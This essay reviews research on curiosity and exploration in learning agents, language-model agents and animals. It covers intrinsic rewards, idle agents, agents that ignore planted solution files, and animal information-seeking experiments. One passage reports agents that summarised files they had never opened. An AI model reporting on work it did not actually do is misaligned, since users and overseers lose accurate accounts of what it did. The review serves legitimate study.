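Compression progress, a relative of learning progress, rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its data. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with two buttons. One reports an unknown fact about the world as a 0 or 1, the other flips a coin, and the machine then repeats the first result forever. The compressor can't distinguish the informative button from the coin flip by their results. If the designer fixes the compressor before deciding which button does which, at least one of the two arrangements has an optimal policy that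 presses the coin-flip button. The question remains open for a compressor that knows what the possible worlds are. Hou and colleagues prove a more favourable result for their version of learning progress. Under simplifying assumptions about how prediction errors relate to probabilities, its reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds. It is a weighted sum of a policy's errors in imitating a long list of other possible histories. But no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. A policy could wait to read a fact until some computer program stops, so calculating its score would require knowing whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general.

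### From ideal policies to trained agents

These results are about policies that perfectly maximise an objective in small environments, which Viteri and colleagues built to expose the objective's faults. Training may never find such a policy, and an agent may learn a lot while training. The environments are also unusually harsh because choices in them are permanent. If the agent in the maximum occupancy example could return to the start and choose again, with a one-in-three chance of reading the fact each time, it would have a 98% chance of reading it within ten tries. So varied behaviour can gather knowledge when an agent gets enough chances, even if its objective doesn't reward knowledge.

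Viteri and colleagues also ran a planning study on 22 classes of environments, each with four or eight possible worlds. They gave a computer the rules of every world and had it find the best short policies for five objectives. Random action served as a sixth method. Two of the objectives directly minimised the error in imitating 128 three-step plans, either on average or in the worst case.

They first took a three-step policy from each of the six methods. Then they planned again with more steps and counted the classes in which a method's new history could reproduce all six of the original ones with an error of at most 0.02:

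| Method | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Smallest average imitation error | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest worst-case imitation error | 4 | 16 |

With five steps, information gain succeeded twice as often as random action, while the count bonus did only slightly better than random. In a separate test on the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans, three-step policies that minimised the average imitation error beat Brier policies in 18 classes, tied in two and lost in two. The average-error policies lost in 15 classes to policies that minimised the worst-case error while earning at least as much Brier reward. Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and in an earlier benchmark of ten classes, an objective based on imitation error never beat the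 Brier reward, so the study doesn't establish a best objective.

Experiments with learning agents support part of this account. Gruaz and colleagues compared their six rewards across 135 classes of environments. Agents that sought information gain were the best at discovering new states and building an accurate model, while novelty-seekers visited the states most evenly. When a reward appeared late and the researchers announced its location, the information-seekers reached it fastest. Without an announcement, the novelty-seekers found it fastest because they had kept checking everywhere. Surprise-seeking and maximum occupancy agents tended to linger in a room with random transitions even after they had learned enough about it.

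Empowerment-seeking agents did badly because unfamiliar places seemed to offer them little control. Gruaz and colleagues point out that the test is not entirely fair, since most work on empowerment assumes the agent already knows how its world works. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also found that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives in the same learning system. Each agent built a model of its world while exploring, and the researchers tested how well the model supported tasks such as walking or crafting tools. Rewards based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best overall. In Craftax, a survival game that the agents saw as images, many methods based on entropy, skills or empowerment did no better than random exploration.

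However, Keller and colleagues' results do not closely match those from the alarm environment. Simple prediction error did especially well in Craftax before the agents had practised the task, although surprise-seeking fails in the alarm environment. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best score was 15.8, from a method that combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's whole history. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. A reward that fails in an environment designed to expose its faults may still help an agent gather useful knowledge elsewhere.

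In people, too, more varied experience does not always bring more information. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) measured how varied the experience of adults, children and trained agents was and how much information they gained. The adults' experience was more varied than the children's, but both groups gained about the same amount of information.

The table below compares the mechanisms by what they give an agent a reason to do. An agent may still come across novelty or information it has no reason to look for.

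| Mechanism | Variability | Novelty-seeking | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Yes | No | No |
| Constraints alone | Depends on the selection rule | Only if a constraint refers to the agent's history | Only if the agent can't comply without finding something out |
| Homeostatic reward | When the agent's needs require it | No | When information would help to meet a need |
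| Visit counts | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, where unfamiliar states are informative |
| Prediction error | While predictions fail | Partly, since new things are often hard to predict | Partly, but noise pays too |
| Information gain and learning progress | While there is something to learn | Partly, since new things often teach more | Yes |
| Surprise avoidance | Only if it makes the future more predictable | No, it favours the familiar | Only if it makes the future more predictable |
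| Expected free energy | Not for its own sake | No | Yes |
| Maximum occupancy | Yes | No | No |
| Empowerment | Little, since unused options count | No | No |
| State-visitation entropy | Yes, though perhaps only across runs | Only in versions that track past visits | No |
| Skill diversity | Yes, between skills | No | No |
| Exploration learned from task reward | While it pays | No | When information can raise later reward |

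## What language model agents do

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. Developers then train it further, largely by rewarding answers that people prefer and tasks that it completes correctly. They can turn the trained model into an agent by running it in a loop, where the model writes a command and a program runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next command.

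Developers do not usually give language model agents a reward bonus for novelty or information. But the agents' training text includes the work of many curious people, and tasks such as fixing a bug involve exploring, so the agents could have become curious without anyone intending it.

### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from 2025 without giving them a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle the agent wrote a private note to itself, and the next cycle began at once. The agent could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, but it had no other tools. All 18 runs fell into one of three patterns:

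| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimented on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one run, o3 recalled what it knew about how ants find food. It then invented an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with a repellent, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it imagined running it and found four bugs. Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It consulted its notes about itself instead, described the failed prediction as an "exciting discovery", and made a broader prediction for the cycle after that. Opus moved from the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still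 the same ship after all its planks are replaced, to theories of consciousness.

Szeider calls this behaviour spontaneous, but the prompt weakens that claim. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said it "must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that explored was doing roughly what Szeider had asked. The agent also could not stop, because the loop restarted it after every response. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. A useful control would run the same loop with a prompt that doesn't mention exploring.

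All six models got the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the differences between them. GPT-5 and o3 always set themselves projects, and Opus always turned to philosophy. Szeider set the randomness of the models' word choices close to zero, though, so three runs of the same model were likely to be similar. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely reflect what was in each model's training.

There was also very little for these agents to find out. Their only outside source of information was the operator, whom Claude Sonnet 4 messaged an average of 8.3 times per run and o3 0.7 times. No agent asked for more capabilities, not even the one that had written a program it couldn't run. Most reworked what they already knew, which can be inventive but isn't information-seeking. Gemini's experiment came closest to information-seeking because it tested a prediction that could have been wrong, and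 the prediction failed.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, more to look at, in the form of files of records from public services. When the instructions left the task open, the agents opened the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something or settled on a task of their own in only 18.7%. When given an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the records in only 50.0%, so in many runs they summarised files they hadn't read.

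Opening records that nobody has asked about is better evidence of information-seeking than writing essays from memory. But across all conditions, the agents spent 27.3% of their turns rereading files and only 7.9% reading records for the first time. An agent learns nothing by rereading an unchanged file that is still in its context. In about a third of the open-ended runs with records, the agent also wrote that it needed an instruction, so it may have been reading to find out what it was supposed to do.

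An agent that chooses its own tasks doesn't necessarily choose ones it can learn from. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) built a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard exercises for beginners, which suggests it picked what was common in its training text rather than what was least familiar to it. When it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again, because without a record it had no way to favour tasks it hadn't done before. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task with its action and outcome.

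Some activity without a task may be little more than a continuation of earlier activity. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced agents' task descriptions with "xxxx" partway through the task. Many agents kept acting, some after noting that the task was missing. In commercial products, the activity may come from a schedule. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) traces everything that three task agents (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes) did while idle to schedules, such as a nightly self-improvement cycle. The only system that acted while idle without a schedule or other trigger was a companion whose designers had given it a background thought process and changing moods.

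### Solutions in plain sight

An agent can also show curiosity by looking into something odd that it comes across during a task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably see it. They used three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's folder. In AppWorld, it was a command that, according to the help page, "returns the complete solution to this task".

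The table gives the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared in the agent's input, and then the percentage in which the agent opened, ran or otherwise tried to use it. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

| | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
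| AppWorld | 97.5 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The solutions therefore helped less than one might expect. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench.

The Terminal-Bench figures are more striking because the prompt had told the agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. With no instruction to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1% of runs. This rose to 30.1% when the prompt told it to explore and "be curious", and to 37.1% when the prompt told it to investigate every file. The last prompt also worked best when there was no solution to find, so exploring was useful in itself.

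When Engländer and colleagues then added an editor for changing files directly to the agents' tools, gpt-oss-120b solved more of the SWE-Bench tasks but used the solution less often, in 11.3% of runs instead of 17.4%. They suspect that an agent with a dedicated tool uses it immediately and skips the inspection it would otherwise need.

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench. Among the runs in which it saw the solution, the model used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting, 37% at the middle one and 46% at the highest. On AppWorld the rate stayed close to zero at every setting. Making the model's word choices more random had almost no effect, which fits the distinction between variability and curiosity.

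The training data also made a difference. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the copy trained on AppWorld succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution in fewer runs (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts at each task, the more broadly trained copy solved slightly more of the tasks at least once.

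A possible reason is that the training examples contain few surprises. An expert who runs a command usually gets the kind of result they wanted, so a model that imitates the expert learns to look for particular things and overlook others. The researchers tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, but none made the agents use the solutions more.

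### Incurious or unwilling to cheat?

An agent might also avoid using a solution because that would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues asked GLM-4.7 to classify what the agents wrote after seeing a solution that they did not use. No agent wrote that it suspected a trap. In more than 96% of these cases on SWE-Bench, the agents' reasoning did not mention the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention it in 50% of cases, mentioned it and moved on in 45%, and wrote that it preferred its own approach in 5%.

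This doesn't settle the matter, because the classifier had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be dishonest, and an agent that mentioned a solution and moved on could have been reluctant without saying so. The prompts also told the agents to complete the task "all by yourself". The same sentence forbade asking the user for help, but an agent could have taken "all by yourself" more broadly.

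Changing the file name provides better evidence. When the researchers put the solution in a file called "README.md", gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly as often as when the file was called "solution.sh". Avoiding cheating would not be a reason to leave an ordinary README unopened. In another test, the researchers prompted the agent, just after it first saw the solution, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised use from 37% to 53%, and an explicit instruction to run the file raised it to 95%.

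Inattention explains the Terminal-Bench results better than scruples do. The AppWorld results are less clear, because the command's function was plain from its help page and the researchers did not test a neutral label there. Even so, in 99.6% of the AppWorld runs where GLM-4.7 ignored the command, it did not mention it either, which is more like overlooking the command than deciding against it.

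An agent that doesn't notice an odd file hasn't had a chance to be curious about it. But in Berlyne's account, curiosity begins when something novel or incongruous disturbs an animal, so these agents often lacked the first step of curiosity. They were also busy with a task, and people who are concentrating on a job miss things too. The same models might notice more with time to spare.

### Training that narrows the search

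In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put each agent in three simulated worlds described in text: a household, a science laboratory and a game about crafting objects. They gave the agent no task and told it to explore freely for up to 100 steps, gathering as much useful information as it could. They measured its coverage, the percentage of a list of important places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. A second agent, always Qwen3-4B, then read a summary of what the explorer had learned and attempted tasks in the same world.

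| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the second agent's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training the two Qwen models to complete tasks made them worse explorers. The effect on Qwen3-4B was largest in the laboratory, where its coverage fell from 29.3% to 12.9%. In the household, coverage fell slightly, from 35.5% to 32.8%, although the trained model took nearly twice as many steps. A reward for finishing the current task gives an agent no credit for knowledge that will be useful only later. LaMer, which credited early attempts for later successes, had the opposite effect.

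Training on tasks does not necessarily harm exploration. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, presumably had a lot of this training and still found almost everything. The models that lost coverage were small and had practised on a narrow range of tasks. Ye and colleagues told every agent to explore, so their experiment measures how well agents explore on request and doesn't show whether they would explore unasked.

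The researchers restored the ability by adding exploration runs that rewarded coverage directly, one for every five task runs. This raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it explored before each task. In failed runs, an agent trained this way repeated itself 24.9% of the time instead of 63.4%, and sought information 7.5% of the time instead of 1.0%. This is useful, but the researchers had put discovery into the reward, as engineers do with novelty bonuses.

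Agents also need to make sense of what they find. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out hidden rules by experiment, for example in a network of lights where one switch may affect several others. The best of more than 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, succeeded in 44% of the tasks. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of interest, because an agent can run many experiments and draw the wrong conclusions from them.

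### Settling too early

Agents can also stop looking before they know enough. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly chose which of two other agents would answer an arithmetic question. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had chosen each helper and how well that helper had done. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 30 runs of 50 questions each. All three models tended to pick one helper within the first few questions and stay with it, and in many runs they picked the worse one.

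A simple rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent tries each helper once and then always chooses the one with the better record. If the better helper gets its first question wrong and the worse one gets its first question right, the better helper's record stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the agent never returns to the better helper. This happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs.

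The mistake does little harm here, since an agent that always uses the worse helper loses five correct answers out of 50 on average. The two helpers are also hard to tell apart. An agent that gave each of them 25 questions would find the better one ahead only about 72% of the time. The models' fault is that they stopped checking so early. In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues explicitly prompted agents to balance trying new helpers against using good ones, and these agents often did worse than agents that chose at random. A calculated bonus for uncertainty, much like the one Strehl and Littman studied, worked better.

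The wording of a problem also affects how much a model explores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) offered models three options with rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and scored each model from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). A standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty scored 0.15. In the middle column below, the options were named with random strings of letters and digits. In the last column, the worst option was named "Highest" and the best was named "Lowest".

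| Model | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Two of the three models did about as well as the standard method when the options had meaningless names. When the names were misleading, Qwen and OLMo mostly chose the option that sounded best, so they seldom discovered that another gave a higher reward. Their failure seems to come more from relying on what the names suggest than from a general inability to explore.

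Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, making them −25, −50 and −75. The best choice and the differences between the options stayed the same, but the models explored much more. The researchers suggest that models have learned from their training text what rewards usually look like, so they treat a negative one as a sign to try something else. A model that explores for this reason is reacting to apparent failure, as Ashby's homeostat does, and it may not try another option when the first one gives a high enough reward.

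### Five requirements

These experiments measure different things under similar names. Amayuelas and colleagues turn their stricter standard into tests that researchers can run without looking inside the model:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds to actions | Ask the agent to predict the result of an action and compare it with what happens |
| Improve those predictions through interaction | Check that errors on new cases fall after the agent has made some observations, and fall more than for an agent without them |
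| Act in order to learn | Offer actions that are about equally useful for the task. The agent should prefer the more informative one, and stop preferring it when researchers remove its internal reward for learning |
| Keep the improvement | Clear the text the model is reading. Accuracy should survive, unless researchers also erase whatever the agent has saved |

The fifth requirement is that the agent decides for itself what is worth investigating. This requirement applies only to what the paper calls open-ended curiosity, and the paper proposes no test for it.

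Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language agents explore "stochastically" rather than curiously. Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed, and only its input text changes. Sampling more randomly or generating many answers produces variety without teaching the model anything about its surroundings. They object to methods that give a model a "curiosity" bonus for writing text to which it assigns low probability, since this rewards unusual output whether or not the model has learned about the world. They also discuss Voyager, an agent that saves useful pieces of code but doesn't choose actions for what they might teach it.

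The main objection is that a model can learn without any change to its weights, through in-context learning, which is improvement that comes from material in the model's input. An agent that reads the results of ten experiments may predict the eleventh much better, and some researchers interpret this as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, with some limitations, but reply that it does not by itself make an agent choose informative actions and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the input.

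Both points are right, but a model with fixed weights might still be curious. Duan and colleagues' network explored new mazes with fixed weights because its training had taught it how to explore. Forgetting is a problem for the system as a whole, and an agent can deal with it by writing down what it learns and reading it later. Amayuelas and colleagues allow for this, as long as the agent also acts in order to learn.

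They also concede that if researchers can't tell from a system's design whether it contains the necessary parts, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it isn't curious. This weakens their main claim, because much of what a language model computes is hidden in this way. The third test is also hard to complete for an ordinary language agent, because the agent has no separate reward for learning that researchers could remove.

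The first half of that test would still be informative. Suppose an agent has finished its work and has some steps left. Its folder contains a report it has read, a report it hasn't, and a file of random characters, none of which will affect how anyone rates its work. If the agent prefers the unread report to the other two, and its prompt doesn't mention exploring, it would show some functional curiosity. If it opens new files of random characters as readily as unread reports, it would be seeking novelty.

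Some systems already come close to meeting the first four requirements. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, which keeps a set of written hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them as results come in, and favors actions whose outcomes the hypotheses predict badly. As with Pathak's agents, the designers specified the curiosity.

### Using in-context learning to reward curiosity

In-context learning might reduce the computation needed to reward learning progress, since a model that learns from its input needs no retraining after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues froze the weights of such a model and used its predictions to reward a separate policy that decided what to observe.

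They propose a new reward for an observation $s_t$, which measures how much it helps the model to predict everything that comes later:

$$r_t = \sum_{k>t} \Big[\log p(s_k \mid \text{all earlier observations}) - \log p(s_k \mid \text{all earlier observations except } s_t)\Big]$$

The first flip of the coin that is either fair or two-headed has an information gain of 0.31 bits. If the agent will flip the coin only once more, the average reward for the first flip is 0.07 bits, because the information has little chance to be useful. With ten more flips, the average reward rises to 0.31 bits.

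This works because each flip is independent, but it fails when one observation depends on the previous one. For example, a machine might flip a fair coin and show each result twice. Even if the agent already knows exactly how the machine works, seeing the first display lets the model predict the second, which earns 1 bit every time. The agent could therefore watch forever without learning anything about the machine, as it might watch a noisy television.

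Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. When the world is partly random and its present state affects what happens next, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions matches information gain in every case. But when each result depends only on the chosen action and on fixed facts about the world, their reward approaches information gain from below as the run gets longer. Ordinary learning progress is, on average, at least as large as information gain. In-context learning can provide learning progress too, if the agent imagines repeating the action it has just taken.

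Three experiments of this second kind support the theory. In one, a policy had to learn the shape of an unknown surface by measuring it at different points, and the measurements were much noisier in some areas than in others. A policy rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas and learned less than one that chose points at random. Policies trained on the new reward or on learning progress did about as well as one trained directly on the final test. The other two experiments used the code-breaking game Mastermind and a puzzle about how potions transform stones. In both, rewarding surprise worked well until the researchers added noise, which made it do worse than random choice.

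The researchers trained these sequence models specially on simulated data. Large general-purpose models are often less well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match real frequencies less closely, so they might be worse at judging what is informative. The frozen model only made predictions, and the policy sought information because the researchers rewarded it for doing so. The experiment therefore does not show that in-context learners are curious.

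### Curiosity as a character trait

Developers sometimes train a model to be curious as part of its personality. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had begun to train its Claude models to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model wrote several replies to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted the intended character, and Anthropic used the rankings to train it further.

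If a model with this training expresses curiosity, the behaviour is not emergent, because the developer specified the trait. This makes Szeider's results harder to interpret, since two of the six models were Claude models. Opus's tendency towards philosophy could have come from its character training, its other training, the prompt or some mixture of these, and 18 runs of already trained models can't separate these causes.

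Character training could produce curious talk without much information-seeking, because it rewards replies for sounding like a certain character, not for what the model finds out. But a trained trait need not be superficial, just as herding is real behavior in sheepdogs even though breeders selected for it. If character training led a model to open the unread report when nothing depended on it, the model would have functional curiosity.

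Conversation is a poor place to look for the difference. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four collections of chats, one of which contains replies written by people. The models were mostly old ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers labelled between 17% and 28% of the questions "curiosity-oriented", such as "What assumptions are you making?" Many of the others asked for details of the task or offered to continue. Borah and colleagues use the term only for observable behaviour, and a question about someone's assumptions may be meant to make the user think, even if the model has no use for the answer.

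Comparing a model before and after its character training would be more revealing. As Engländer and colleagues point out, a model that has only learned to predict text can't yet work as an agent. Nobody can therefore observe directly whether reading human writing is enough to make an agent curious. But a developer could train two copies of such a model on the same tasks and give only one of them a curious character. If both copies then preferred the unread report, the preference would have come from something other than the character training.

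## A drive that works like curiosity and a feeling of curiosity

A language model that opened the unread report when nothing depended on it might have a standing drive to seek information, or it might have worked out that reading reports usually helps. Neither explanation would show whether the model feels anything. Nate Soares's essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people call curiosity. The first is a set of behaviours, such as noticing something confusing and working at it until it makes sense. The second is the drive that evolution gave people to make them behave this way. The third is discovery that people value for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun.

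### From the behaviour to the drive

Soares is answering people who expect any AI that learns to be curious just as we are. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that achieves difficult things has to learn a great deal about the world.
2. To learn it, the AI has to do what curious people do and follow up whatever surprises it.
3. In people, a drive produces this behaviour, and people also value discovery for its own sake.
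4. So a capable AI will have the drive and value discovery too.

Soares accepts the first three steps but not the conclusion, which needs two more premises. One is that only a drive can produce the behaviour. Soares compares curiosity with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid trucks, but it doesn't need a fear of death to do so, because it can work out that a wrecked robot fetches no coffee. Likewise, the agent with two levers tried the unknown one only when the expected reward justified it. Nagel gives the larger example of AlphaZero, which trained by playing chess against itself. Its rewards depended only on the results of its games, yet it learned more about chess than any person has.

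The other missing premise is that anyone with a drive also values what it leads to. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't is a counterexample.

This shows that a capable AI could lack a curiosity drive, but not that it probably will. The commenter who pointed out that an AI first has to become capable expects powerful AIs to have such drives by default, unless developers go to some trouble to prevent it. Chess is a favourable case for Soares because every game soon ends in a result. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, had no reward for curiosity either, and Nagel reports that it failed to score a single point on *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training. (Another agent did score there without a novelty bonus, so a bonus is helpful but not indispensable.)

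A drive that helps in training affects the finished AI only if it lasts. Another commenter on the essay gives an example from evolution of a motive that outlives its original purpose. People evolved an aversion to death because the dead have no more children, but the commenter would not be content to die after having a million children. This is only one case, though, and developers can keep training a model after a drive has stopped being useful. Soares accepts that an AI might develop something like a drive, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely this is, which probably varies between systems.

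### Telling a drive from a calculation

Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a drive as a temporary need, such as thirst, that competes with other drives and goes away when the animal satisfies it. An agent that only calculates what information is worth can behave in much the same way for as long as information is useful. These tests should help to tell them apart:

| Test | An agent that only calculates | An agent with a drive for information |
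|---|---|---|
| The information can't affect any later choice | Doesn't look | Looks anyway |
| The information costs something | Pays no more than it expects to get back | Pays more than that |
| The agent already has the answer | Stops looking | Stops, or turns to another question |
| The agent is also hungry or in danger | Looks only if that helps it to find food or safety | Sometimes looks first anyway |

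Suppose some information would bring an agent an extra reward of V later on, and would remove I bits of uncertainty. The calculating agent will pay up to V for it. An agent with a drive will pay up to

$$V + wI$$

where w is the price it puts on a bit. If an experimenter makes the information useless, V is zero. The calculating agent then pays nothing, while the other still pays up to wI. Branwen makes a similar point in his comment on Soares's essay. An agent that explores optimally may look curious to a casual observer, but it will ignore information in some cases where the observer expects it to be interested.

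The third test can't distinguish a drive from a calculation, because both agents stop looking. It does help rule out a habit of looking or a liking for the thing looked at.

According to *Comparative curiosity*, some researchers call an animal curious only if it gives up a reward for information, cannot use the information strategically, and gives up a larger reward when more information is available. The paper objects that few situations meet these conditions. An ape that tastes an unfamiliar food learns something useful and gives up nothing, so it would not count as curious, whatever its motive.

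### What animals give up for useless news

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that combine the first two tests. An animal chooses between two options that each lead to a short wait (ten seconds, for example) and then to food or nothing. If it picks the informative option, a signal immediately shows which outcome is coming. If it picks the other one, the signal is unrelated to the outcome, and the animal finds out only after the wait. In both cases, the signal can't change the outcome or bring the food sooner.

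Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, found that macaques waiting for water sought advance news of how much they would get. In a 2015 study described by the University of Rochester, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues found that monkeys chose a gamble with early news of the outcome even when its winnings were up to 25% smaller.

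If the chance of winning is one half and the usual prize is m, a gamble is worth m/2 on average, and one with a prize 25% smaller is worth 3m/8. A monkey therefore gives up at most m/8 for one bit of useless information. An appetite for information alone would not explain why the monkeys were also more curious when the prize was bigger, since the information still amounted to one bit.

Mice do something similar. Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn't you like to know?* an experiment in which thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports, with the same chance of water at each. At one port, a smell signalled whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78% of the time and entered it 220 milliseconds faster on average. They still preferred it when it gave them less water, as long as the difference was only 4 to 6 microlitres. Pigeons and starlings have a much stronger preference,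 choosing the informative option even when it is five times less rewarding.

These results have a rival explanation. A signal that often comes before food can become attractive in itself, like the sound of a clicker to a trained dog. The informative option produces this signal whenever the animal wins. If the signal for bad news puts the animal off only slightly, the option will be attractive overall, even to an animal that doesn't mind uncertainty. A related idea is that people and animals enjoy looking forward to a reward once they know it is coming. *The value of what's to come* (2020) found activity in people's brains that followed this pleasure during a wait and was separate from the reward they expected. Either idea would explain the monkeys' greater interest in big prizes.

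Researchers can test the rival explanation, that the animal likes good news, by using a light that signals only bad news. If food and an empty dish are equally likely, a light that comes on only before an empty dish provides one bit of information, because its absence means that food is coming. A light that comes on only before food provides the same amount. An animal that wants to reduce its uncertainty should value both lights, while one that likes good news should value only the light that signals food.

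Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons show little interest in the informative option when only the bad outcome has a clear signal, but rats still preferred it when no noticeable signal announced food. The case for curiosity is therefore stronger in rats than in pigeons, though signals of food seem to attract rats as well. Goldfish showed no preference for information. The researchers who tested them take this as a hint that ordinary conditioning, which is widespread among animals, isn't always enough to produce the preference.

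Another way to exclude good news is to offer no reward. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game of hide-and-seek with no food reward. Two buttons made a puppet appear with different amounts of visual noise. When the monkeys could see the difference, their choices shifted towards the button that produced a moderate amount. Similarly, people tend to be most curious when they know a little.

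Animals do less well on the third test because they often look even when they already have the answer. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys saw one cue about a coming reward and could then search a display for a second cue. They searched even when the first cue had already revealed the outcome. The timing and strength of their licking showed that they knew when the reward was due and how likely it was, so they had not mistaken the search for a way to earn it. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, monkeys looked for hidden food more often when they couldn't tell which tube it was in, but they also looked in 44% of trials where it was obvious. Looking takes little effort, so the monkeys may have been checking, or they may just like the sight of food.

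The best evidence that a drive to explore competes with other motives comes from older experiments that Nagel describes. Rats that had gone without food for 24 hours returned to cages with fresh bedding and explored the bedding before they ate. Other rats, neither hungry nor thirsty, crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach unfamiliar places. Octopuses handled food more when they were hungry but explored plastic toys equally often whether hungry or full, so hunger probably didn't cause their interest in the toys.

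The student newspaper Yale Daily News reported an experiment that doesn't fit this pattern. It used a machine that lit up, made a sound and gave out food when someone put the right toys on it. Monkeys tried combinations of toys to set it off, but they didn't investigate in this way after the researchers detached the food dispenser. Young children in a nearly identical experiment had been willing to explore without a reward.

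Children also look into outcomes they can no longer change. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a card game in which four- and five-year-olds could use "X-ray glasses" to see the card they had not chosen. Three quarters of them used the glasses at least sometimes, and it made no difference whether they would get to play the round again. In another game, adults earned points by pumping up a balloon that burst at a random limit, and some paid to find out afterwards how far they could have pumped it.

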